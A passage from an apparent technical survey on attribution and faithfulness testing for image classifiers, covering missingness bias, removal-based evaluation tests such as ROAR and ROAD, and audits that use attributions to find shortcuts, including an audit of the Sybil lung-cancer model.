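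The order of the patches can still change, because Shapley values average probabilities from images with different amounts of masking, and each masking level has its own temperature. Adding one patch can move an image into another level. If the temperature then changes from 1 to 1.5, logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.88, even if the patch didn't change the logits. Every patch is equally likely to cause this change of level, so these jumps should add roughly the same amount to every score. MCal's separate maps have the same side effect.

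Apart from these jumps, both methods have an advantage over a fine-tuned surrogate, because correcting the original model's logits can't make a patch matter if it never affects them. A surrogate can learn to recognise a parachute from the sky even if the original model used only the canopy. MCal can't create such a dependence, but it can enlarge an existing one. Suppose the original model gives "parachute" a probability of 0.02 when only the sky is visible and 0.001 when only grass is. MCal might turn this small difference into a confident prediction of "parachute" from the sky, because photographs that produce such logits when masked were usually classified as "parachute" when whole. The sky would then get far more credit than its effect on the original output justifies.

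As designed, both corrections also apply to whole images, though either could be limited to masked images to leave the predictions people use unchanged. ReCalX's lowest masking level starts at zero, so it can change the confidence of the full prediction but not the class. Sridhar and colleagues intend the corrected model to replace the original, and they report that it kept its accuracy on whole images. The explained model would then be the deployed one, but it would differ from the model people first asked about.

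### Whether the bias lies only in the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues say missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output space, because a linear correction of the logits removes most of it. However, an error that arises deep in a network can still be correctable at the output. For example, black squares could disturb attention in every layer, but if the combined effect were to raise the "healthy" logit by a constant amount, subtracting that amount would cancel it.

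In a ViT, the logits are an affine function of the final class token, so applying MCal is equivalent to replacing the last layer with one that can only recombine the old layer's class scores. For the four-class brain scans, MCal works with four numbers computed from the 768-dimensional token, so it can't use evidence that is in the token but not in the logits.

Fitting three corrections to the same masked images would help locate the bias:

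- an affine map on the logits, as in MCal
- a new last layer that uses the whole class token
- fine-tuning of the entire network

If all three predicted the original classes equally well, the term "superficial" would be justified for that model. If the new last layer did much better than MCal, the token would still contain information that the logits lacked. If only full fine-tuning helped, the masking would have disrupted earlier layers. The existing comparison with retraining can't settle this, because it used different masking rates for the two methods and used class frequencies as the metric.

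MCal is also likely to be weaker when the drift depends on where the black patches are, as with Jain and colleagues' flatworm. MCal has one map per masking rate, so it applies the same formula to every arrangement of patches at that rate. If one arrangement adds 1 to a logit and another adds 3, subtracting 2 from both leaves each wrong by 1.

The number of classes may be a bigger obstacle. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each map would have about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it could overfit. They suggest restricting W to its diagonal, which leaves 2,000 numbers. But when they compared MCal with this kind of scaling on the medical images, the scaling's bias was 0.127, 0.202 and 0.166, worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. Fitting the scaling separately for each masking rate might help, if they didn't already do that. They didn't test MCal on ImageNet,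 so its success with vision transformers has been shown only on medical images.

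## Faithfulness tests: checking attributions by deletion and against known answers

Most faithfulness tests also remove patches and run the model on the altered images, so their results can depend on how the model reacts to the removal.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test needs only a ranking of the patches, so it can compare maps from any explanation method. Its score is the average class probability as patches are removed from most to least important, so lower is better. An insertion test starts with every patch removed and adds them back in the same order, so higher is better. Inserting the ten highest-ranked patches of 196 gives the same image as deleting the 186 lowest-ranked, so an insertion test is equivalent to a deletion test that removes the least important patches first.

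Suppose a photograph has three patches, showing a dog's face, its body and the sky. The table gives invented probabilities of "dog" for two ways of removing a patch. Painting the sky patch black lowers the model's probability of "dog", but dropping the sky's token leaves it unchanged.

| Patches removed | Painted black | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| face | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| body | 0.70 | 0.70 |
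| sky | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| face and sky | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| face and body | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| all three | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out with black paint gives the sky 0.50, the face 0.30 and the body 0.20. With token dropping, the face gets 0.40, the body 0.20 and the sky zero. Deleting patches in each map's order and averaging the four probabilities gives these scores:

| | Test with paint | Test with dropping |
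|---|---|---|
| Map made with paint | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Map made with dropping | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Each map scores higher than the other when the test removes patches by the method used to make that map. A researcher who tested only by painting over patches would conclude that the map highlighting the sky is more faithful. Sturmfels and colleagues' blurred baselines and ViT Shapley both benefited from such a match.

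The order of removal can also change how attribution methods rank. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that a method can do well when the most important pixels are removed first and poorly when the least important are removed first.

### Correlation scores

Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the scores, so Covert and colleagues also used a correlation test, which they call "faithfulness". They removed many random sets of patches and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the drop in the prediction.

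On ImageNette, ViT Shapley had a correlation of 0.711. RISE and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, both had 0.704. SmoothGrad, a gradient method that did no better than a random order in the deletion test, still reached 0.703. The likely reason is that the sets of removed patches vary in size. Removing more patches usually lowers the prediction, and if all scores are positive, it also raises the sum of the removed patches' scores. A map that gave every patch the same positive score would probably also have a correlation of about 0.70.

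The results for other classes support this explanation. Removing patches from a picture of a dog tends to raise the probabilities of the other classes, so for those classes the correlation should turn negative for any map with only positive scores. RISE had a correlation of −0.681 and SmoothGrad −0.683, while ViT Shapley, which can give negative scores, had 0.672. A related test, sensitivity-n, removes the same number of patches each time, which avoids the problem. ViT Shapley also did best overall on that test, although leave-one-out beat it for some set sizes.

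All of these correlations used the fine-tuned surrogate to handle missing patches, so they share the deletion test's bias towards ViT Shapley.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to make the altered images familiar. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works like this:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
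2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a map identifies the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply, because the new network has nothing left to learn from.

They justified the extra computation of retraining by comparing two networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs classified 76.68% of them correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. So most of the original network's drop in accuracy didn't come from a lack of information in the remaining pixels. The gap between the two networks may overstate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, though, because a retrained network can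 also learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

Hooker and colleagues ran a small experiment on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were known to carry information about the label. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy soon fell, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

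On ImageNet and two other sets of photographs, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Two variants that combine many noisy maps, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better. The benchmark tested only gradient-based methods on ResNet-50s, so the results don't cover removal-based methods or transformers. It also required training more than a thousand networks.

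The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. The case where accuracy doesn't drop is more troubling. Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies only by the snow, and a map correctly highlights the snow. ROAR removes the snow from every photograph, and the new network learns to tell the animals apart by their faces. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score even though it correctly showed what the original classifier used.

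Hooker and colleagues treat this as redundancy, and expect accuracy to fall once all the redundant evidence is gone. In the wolf example, accuracy would fall only after the test had removed the faces, which the original classifier never used.

### A bias towards smooth maps

ROAR also seems to favour maps that highlight a connected area. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With three methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Four other methods did much better, and the two of these with smooth maps did slightly better than the other two. InputIBA was one of the other two, and smoothing its maps made its result similar to those of the top two.

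*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in ROAD, a later test meant to improve on it. The tests tend to favour smoother maps, although smoothing adds no information about the classifier and so shouldn't improve a measure of faithfulness much. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a test removes scattered pixels, a retrained network can infer them from the pixels in between, as in Hooker and colleagues' experiment with 90% of the pixels missing. Removing a connected blob leaves no pixels in between to infer from.

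Attributions for a vision transformer usually cover whole patches, so every method deletes complete 16 × 16 blocks, which removes some of this advantage. But neighbouring patches share information, so a map that highlights one connected group may still score higher than one that highlights the same number of scattered patches.

### How the mask reveals the label

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the mask. Rong and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test replaces it with a grey area on the same side. The retrained network only has to find the grey area, so its accuracy stays near 100% and the test rates the map as useless.

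They analyse this using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information that the altered image gives about the class, and it limits the accuracy that the retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the information that the mask still adds once the altered image is known.

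In the example, the two sides are equally common and only background remains after removal, so the pixels carry 0 bits and the mask carries 1 bit. If the removed area is visibly grey, the altered image reveals the mask, so the mitigator is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill matches the background so well that nobody can locate the mask, the mitigator is 1 bit and the total is 0, so accuracy falls to 50%, as it should.

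This leak probably explains why several rival methods beat ViT Shapley when Covert and colleagues retrained vision transformers on masked images. Without position embeddings, ViT Shapley again did best when few patches were removed.

A ViT without position embeddings can't use the outline of the mask. It can detect how many patches are black, but the test removes the same number from every image, so the count doesn't help tell the images apart. This makes the second result more credible, but the network that produced it is even less like the original classifier because it also can't use the arrangement of the visible patches.

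Their procedure may also have leaked the label in another way, because they computed each map for the image's true class, even on the test images. ViT Shapley makes different maps for different classes, so its masks can depend on the label even when two images look alike. Attention rollout makes the same map for every class, so it can't leak the label this way. Part of ViT Shapley's poor first result may therefore have come from its maps being class-specific.

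### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), is meant to hide the mask instead of retraining the network. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, a method they call noisy linear imputation. This takes much less computation than a generative model, and it can't restore a missing ear because it has no learned knowledge of dogs or cars.

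They report that method rankings became much more consistent between the two removal orders. They also found that, with this fill, skipping retraining didn't significantly change the results. Skipping it cuts computation by up to 99% and allows them to test the original model.

Requiring the two orders to agree is sensible, but both tests can share a bias, such as the preference for blurry maps. ROAD also works best for scattered pixels, which have visible neighbours on every side. If several adjacent patches are missing, the fill becomes a smooth smear tens of pixels wide, which a network could easily locate. The original model must still classify images with these smears, and its training may not have included anything similar.

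### Training the model for the test

Hase and colleagues instead change how the model is trained. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label and with content removed at random, leaving 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the input. They call this Counterfactual Training. The same model can then be both explained and tested, because it has been trained on altered inputs.

Their experiments used the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. It improved accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods, much as fine-tuning did for Covert and colleagues' vision transformers.

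The training also affected comprehensiveness, the average drop in the model's confidence after removing the 5% to 50% of words that an explanation marks as important. Higher is better. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, it lowered the score of the best explanations found by random search from 55.8 for ordinary models to 31.6 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that explanations can score well more easily when inputs are unfamiliar, because words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme are easier to find.

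This is probably right, but the two scores come from different models. A model trained on incomplete texts may have learned to predict well from the remaining words, so its confidence would fall less. The comparison can't separate the effect of this learned ability from the effect of unfamiliarity. The approach also doesn't help anyone auditing a model that is already in use.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model on randomly masked inputs, so the masks carry no information about the label. During the test, it removes only a random part of the highlighted features, which keeps the inputs close to those used for fine-tuning. This addresses ROAR's leak, but the test again uses a modified copy of the model, so a map could score well by highlighting evidence that only the copy uses.

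### BiCAM and the score of 0.294

Bluecher and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of replacement affects pixel flipping, another name for the deletion test. They proposed scoring attributions by the area under the curve when the least important features are removed first minus the area when the most important are removed first. A replacement that disrupts the model in both orders affects both areas, so the subtraction should cancel some of the effect.

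Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, use the same subtraction to evaluate BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that combines attention with gradients and keeps negative scores. They set patches to zero one at a time and ran the test on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16:

| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
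| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM has the best difference, but AG-CAM, another method based on attention and gradients, does slightly better when the most important patches are deleted first. An ordinary deletion test would therefore have ranked AG-CAM above BiCAM.

ViT Shapley isn't in the table. Su and Luo excluded it because it "achieves only 0.294" on ImageNette, without explaining how they obtained that number. It equals the difference between the insertion and deletion scores in Covert and colleagues' own paper, 0.985 − 0.691, which is probably where it came from. The formula is the same, since inserting the best patches first is equivalent to removing the worst first. The conditions are not:

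| | Su and Luo | Covert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNette, 10 classes |
| Removal | patches set to zero | attention masking |
| Model | ordinary ViT | surrogate fine-tuned on masked images |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.188 |
| ViT Shapley | not tested | 0.294 |

The two evaluations aren't comparable. With only ten classes, the surrogate's deletion scores are high and the differences are small. LRP scores little more than half as high in Covert and colleagues' evaluation as in the other. ViT Shapley's 0.294 was the best result there, well ahead of LRP, so it isn't evidence that the method is worse than BiCAM. Testing both methods on the same images with the same model would show which does better, but training ViT Shapley's explainer for 1,000 classes would take a lot of computation, which is the reason Su and Luo give for leaving ViT Shapley out of another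 comparison.

The choice of settings for BiCAM also shows that a more faithful explanation can be less plausible. On a dataset of everyday scenes, softening the attention weights further would have raised BiCAM's faithfulness score from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the overlap with the labelled objects from 0.370 to 0.206. The published version uses the setting with the better overlap, even though it scored lower on faithfulness.

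### High scores from a black image

A map can highlight pixels that control the model's output and still misrepresent how the model classified the photograph. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed this by optimising the insertion test directly. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), learns five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image. It adjusts the masks to maximise the class score, then averages them into a map.

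Without further constraints, EQO had the highest insertion score on every network tested, but its maps were scattered fragments. Zhang and McMillan suspected that the masks activated the class through features that had played no part in the original prediction, an effect they call pathway rerouting.

In their simplest check, they ran EQO with DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, 999 times on an entirely black image, aiming for a different ImageNet class each time. The model predicted the requested class in 99.5% of the runs. The shape of a mask was enough to produce almost any prediction because the replacement value was zero after normalisation, which is the mean colour, so masks could create patterns by mixing it with black.

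Zhang and McMillan then added ClipGrad, a rule that blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the original image. The success rate on the black image fell to 0.1%, or one class in 999. On real photographs, the insertion score fell too:

| DeiT-Small | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQO without constraints | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.660 |
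| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.457 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.444 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.545 | 0.243 | 0.302 |

AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and Extremal Perturbation is a removal-based method that searches for the most influential area of a given size. The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from the other two. The method that can get a black image classified as any class has the highest combined score by a wide margin, so subtracting the score for one removal order from the score for the other doesn't guard against this failure. Extremal Perturbation beat AttnLRP on insertion but had the worst deletion score of the seven methods tested, so it is hard to say how well removal-based methods do in general.

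A second check tests whether an explanation depends on the features behind the original prediction. In convolutional networks, Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that mattered most for the whole photograph until the class probability had halved, then repeated the insertion test. Unconstrained EQO kept about 80% of its insertion score, while the other methods in the main comparison kept 36% to 46%. RISE kept the least, at 36% and 38% on the two networks, so there is no sign that ordinary removal-based methods rely on other channels in the way that unconstrained EQO does.

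The check was less informative on DeiT-Small, where Zhang and McMillan masked patch tokens instead of channels. Unconstrained EQO kept 45% of its score and the ClipGrad version 40%, but AttnLRP kept 47%. For the transformer, they rely more on the black image and on a comparison of activations. That comparison partly favours ClipGrad by design, since ClipGrad limits changes to the same activations.

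EQO was deliberately designed to attack the metric, so a high insertion score is less suspicious when it comes from a method that never optimised for it. But developers often choose between versions of a method by their insertion or deletion scores, which weakly optimises for those scores too. For any method that learns a mask, running it on a black image is a safeguard that takes little compute.

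### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds (Hesse et al., 2023) avoids unfamiliar images by including missing parts in the training data. The dataset consists of computer-generated birds whose parts, such as the beak or the tail, can be left out when the image is rendered, and its training set includes birds with missing parts. If the model's output changes when the beak is left out, the change is therefore a response to the missing beak and not to a black square covering it. That change measures the beak's importance, and researchers can compare it with the score that an attribution gives to the same area.

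The answer is known only for models trained on these birds. Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, point out that it isn't obvious how the results carry over to real photographs. Rendered birds have clean outlines and a fixed list of parts, while a photograph may contain a watermark, a blurred background or an unlisted texture. A method that works on the birds could still fail on such cues. Training on birds with missing parts also makes the models unusually good at handling removal, so a removal-based method has an easier task than it would with an ordinary classifier.

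Badisa and Channappayya adapted the idea to photographs. They used PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet in which people have outlined the parts of each object, and removed parts with an infill model. They tested eight versions of attention-based and gradient-based explanations, but no removal-based methods, on four vision transformers, without retraining the transformers.

One of their metrics removes a single part at a time and compares the order of the resulting drops with the order of the attribution scores. They rescale the rank correlation ρ to (1 + ρ)/2, so a score of 50% means no relationship. Converting their results back gives these average correlations:

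| Model | Worst method | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| ViT-Large | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| ViT-MAE | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| ViT-DINO | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The published scores of 65% to 86% make the methods look better than they are. For ViT-Base and ViT-Large, even the best method ranked the parts only moderately well, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

Another test removed parts in order of importance and averaged the accuracy. For ViT-MAE, removing the parts with the most attention first gave an average of 28.8%, and removing those with the least attention first gave 26.7%. The attention map's order was therefore slightly worse than its reverse.

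ViT-MAE and ViT-DINO responded similarly to black patches and infill, whereas infill clearly helped ViT-Base. Badisa and Channappayya attribute the difference to ViT-MAE and ViT-DINO having been trained on partial images. This fits the evidence that a model's prior exposure to missing patches matters more than the value that replaces them.

The infill images were closer to the original dataset than masked ones, as measured by a statistical distance, but they aren't guaranteed to be in-distribution for the model. The choice of infill model also affects the test's result. Badisa and Channappayya chose theirs by looking at examples. They rejected two candidates, including LaMa, because these painted the missing parts back in, and picked MI-GAN partly because it tended to continue the background.

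The test can remove only parts of the object, which is a more serious limit for anyone looking for shortcuts. A classifier may recognise wolves by the snow around them, but the test never removes the snow, so a map can't score higher for highlighting it.

### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues later proposed the in-domain single deletion score for ordinary photographs. They train the classifier on images with a missing patch, then remove one patch at a time and check whether the drops in the classifier's output follow the order of the attribution scores. The inputs stay close to the training data because so little of the image is missing. The test also uses the same model that the attributions explain.

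A test that deletes one patch at a time and measures the drop in the model's output favours leave-one-out, whose scores are exactly those drops. Leave-one-out gets a perfect result if it removes patches in the same way as the test. That may be fair if the question is how much each patch matters while the others are present. But the test can't show whether leave-one-out is better than a Shapley value, which measures something different. A map can also do well on the test while giving zero to redundant patches, such as those showing a dog's two ears.

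Badisa and Channappayya's single-part metric has the same property. A leave-one-out method that inpainted whole parts with MI-GAN would have a correlation of 1 for every model, whatever MI-GAN filled the gaps with.

### Planted features

Researchers get the strongest kind of known answer by controlling what the model can learn. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) modify a dataset so that a planted feature predicts the label and the original content doesn't. For example, if researchers assign labels at random and add a small mark to every image of one class, a classifier that reaches high accuracy on new images must be using the mark, so a faithful attribution should highlight it.

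Covert and colleagues decided against such tests because, they argue, a planted answer describes what a model should depend on, which may differ from what it does depend on. The objection is good when the original content also predicts the label. With Sturmfels and colleagues' digits, for instance, a network could have used either the bright corner or the digit. The objection is much weaker when the labels are random, because high accuracy then shows that the model uses the mark.

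Even then, the known answer is incomplete, because it identifies the area that must matter but not how to divide the credit within it. If only one class has the mark, it isn't clear what a map should highlight for the other class, since the evidence there is the mark's absence. A classifier that relies on a single artificial cue is also much simpler than one that combines fur, shape and background, so a method could pass this test and fail on an ordinary photograph.

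The choice of mark can also decide which removal method passes. Suppose the mark is a black square in one corner, and the model has learned to detect black squares anywhere. Painting patches black would add the mark to every altered image, and covering the real mark with black would change nothing, so the map would miss the only feature the model uses. Dropping the token would remove the mark without adding another, so the same explanation method could pass.

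## Evidence from safety audits: can these attributions reveal what a model relies on?

Researchers running a planted-feature test know which cue the model uses because they put it there, but a safety auditor has to work out what a finished model relies on. The usual worry is that it relies on a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging, because a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. Accuracy rarely exposes a shortcut because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, test images often contain the same one as the training images. The score therefore stays high until the model moves to a new environment.

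How much harm a misleading attribution does depends on why the auditor wants it. An auditor searching for shortcuts can tolerate a few false alarms, since follow-up tests can catch them. Missing a shortcut is more serious when the auditor is trying to rule one out, because a faulty model may then be put into use. If a hospital stores an attribution map with each diagnosis to document the decision, an error in the map becomes part of the patient's record, and a later reader usually can't rerun the model to find it.

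### Scoring the tokens outside the object

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* turns leave-one-out scores into a measure of how much a model relies on the surroundings of an object. It computes the scores by token dropping, sorts the tokens into those inside a hand-drawn box around the object and those outside, and calculates two ratios:

- A-TSI is the average score outside the box divided by the average score inside.
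- M-TSI is the highest score outside the box divided by the highest score inside.

If the most important token inside the box lowers the probability by 0.04 and the most important one outside lowers it by 0.08, M-TSI is 2. The paper treats any value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

The experiments used three ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet's validation images. One learned from labels throughout, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from unlabelled images. The analysis left out 11,221 images in which the box covered more than 160 tokens. The table shows the average M-TSI for the remaining images.

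| Photographs | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct (26,317) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings, although all three models have the same architecture. In some photographs, the highest scores fell on a watermark, which is the kind of result an audit is meant to find.

Other high values are harder to interpret. Among the photographs that all three models classified correctly, the supervised model's highest class average was 4.99, for "space bar". The box in those photographs covers only the bar, and ImageNet has a separate class for typewriter keyboards with nearly identical pictures. A model can hardly identify a space bar without looking at the keys around it, so the high value reflects the labels more than a fault in the model. The paper lists tiny objects and inconsistent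 boxes among the causes of high scores.

The method assumes that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. This assumption is too strong in general, since small medical classifiers handle missing patches poorly, but it is reasonable here because each run removes only 0.5% of the image.

M-TSI has a different problem, which comes from taking a maximum. Suppose the object covers 20 tokens and all 196 scores are random noise from the same distribution. The highest score has a 176/196 chance of falling outside the box because more tokens are there. M-TSI would therefore exceed 1 in about 90% of photographs, even though the model had no preference for the background. For the supervised model, the average M-TSI on correctly classified images was 0.88 for objects of up to 40 tokens and 0.51 for objects of 121 to 160. The paper concludes that M-TSI detects spurious correlations better when objects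 are small, but at least part of this gap may come from the larger number of tokens outside the box. Shuffling the scores among the tokens and recomputing the ratio would show how much.

The scores are also small. Removing the supervised model's most influential token lowered the probability of the correct class by only 0.06 on average, so the index often divides one small number by another. Leave-one-out underestimates the importance of redundant patches. A watermark that spans four patches may get a low score on each of them, so a low index can't rule out a shortcut.

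The paper acknowledges that no ground-truth labels were available to validate the index, so it compares the index with a second method, which adds random noise to either the object or its surroundings and checks which change lowers the probability more. On 4,375 photographs from 20 classes, the two methods agreed in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases on whether the surroundings mattered more, depending on the model and the ratio. This is weaker support than it seems, because two independent methods that each answered "no" for 80% of the photographs would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

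### Shortcuts the auditor doesn't suspect

Using the index requires marking the object first, but not guessing what the shortcut is. Many other demonstrations show only that a map can confirm a shortcut the researchers already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the auditor doesn't know the shortcut in advance.

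They trained convolutional networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each "spurious" model's training set, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

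They then compared heat maps from both kinds of model, using a score for visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tag visible, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
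| Normal model, tag visible, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious against normal model, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it (first row), but they also tend to highlight it when the model doesn't (second row). An auditor who saw a bright tag could easily conclude that a sound model relies on it. With the blurred background, none of the methods gave a reliable signal, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

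The third row covers an auditor who has only ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. The two models' maps did differ for three of the four methods, where the similarity is weak by the paper's own scale. But an auditor normally has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The same limit applies to maps made by removing patches.

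Removal methods may not produce the same false alarms, because all four tested methods use gradients. If a model ignores the tag, dropping the tag's tokens should hardly change its output. Painting over the tag might still change the output, because the model could react to the paint.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

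| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Similar training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, so users must already suspect which concept matters. The heat maps helped somewhat, since people who had them rated the spurious model one point below the normal one. But their median rating of 3 was neutral, which wouldn't keep a faulty model out of use.

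In Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment, most participants found the snow cue with LIME's help, without a hint. The snow was large and visible, so a few maps were enough. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general pessimism about explanation methods, arguing that some may detect unknown shortcuts. The disagreement is partly about which methods and shortcuts to test, and neither study settles it for removal-based maps of vision transformers.

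The switching test that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models may be more useful to an auditor than the heat maps. It directly checks whether adding a tag changes the prediction, and it needs only the model's outputs. But it works only for cues that someone has already thought of, so heat maps may be most useful for suggesting cues to test.

### An audit of a lung-cancer model

Published audits of vision transformers in clinical use seem to be rare. The most thorough recent audit with Shapley values examines Sybil, a model that predicts six-year lung cancer risk from a single CT scan. Sybil is a three-dimensional convolutional network with an attention branch, not a vision transformer, so an auditor can't drop its tokens. It has done well in many clinical validation studies, but these measured its accuracy without testing what its predictions depended on.

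In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) used lung nodules, the small growths that radiologists look for, as the players in the Shapley calculation. To remove a nodule, they replaced it with healthy tissue using a generative model. They ran Sybil on every combination of kept and removed nodules and computed a score for each nodule and each pair.

This choice avoids two problems that patches cause. A scan with five nodules has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of nodules, so the scores can be computed without sampling. And because a nodule rarely takes up more than 0.1% of the lung, a scan with every nodule removed is still almost entirely real and looks like an ordinary scan. Shapley values over 196 patches, by contrast, depend on images with most of their patches missing.

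Two radiologists examined 20 cubes of real tissue and 20 from which the generative model had removed a nodule. They told the two kinds apart 57% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. But with so few cubes, it is hard to rule out a true accuracy of 65%, and an image that fools a radiologist may still be out of distribution for a network. A second check is more convincing. When the researchers replaced random parts of the lung away from the nodules with generated tissue, Sybil's output hardly changed, so the generated tissue alone wasn't causing the effects.

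The scores also fit Sybil's outputs almost perfectly in most scans, which Sobieski and colleagues take as evidence that Sybil treats nodules as separate units. Part of that fit is automatic, because a scan with two nodules has four combinations and the model of the scores has four adjustable numbers (a baseline, one for each nodule and one for the pair), so it always fits exactly.

The audit found both sensible behaviour and serious faults in Sybil. The model often gave most weight to the nodule that would worry a radiologist. But in one patient with cancer, it predicted a high risk almost entirely from the background, while the nodules made no net contribution. The prediction was correct, so a validation study would have counted it as a success.

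In another patient, who had no cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes stuck to the chest. This is a relative figure, so replacing the electrodes could have lowered the risk from 10% to 5% or from 80% to 40%. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil associates electrodes with severely ill patients. They consider such a shortcut unacceptable in a deployed model, though a larger test would be needed to show how often it changes a decision. Their check with random regions covered only the inside of the lung, so it doesn't show how Sybil reacts to generated content outside the body.

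They emphasise that their method needs only inputs and outputs. This holds for the nodule scores, but they found the electrodes by looking at the regions Sybil's attention branch highlighted, which requires access to the model's internals. Someone testing a closed product would need another way to choose regions, such as testing everything visible outside the body.

They also did the reverse, inserting real nodules from other patients into 12 scans at about 200,000 positions in total. Sybil responded more weakly to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts. Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in the response, so the effect is uneven. Removing nodules could not have mapped this weakness as fully, because each patient has nodules in only a few places.

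### Demonstrations on public datasets

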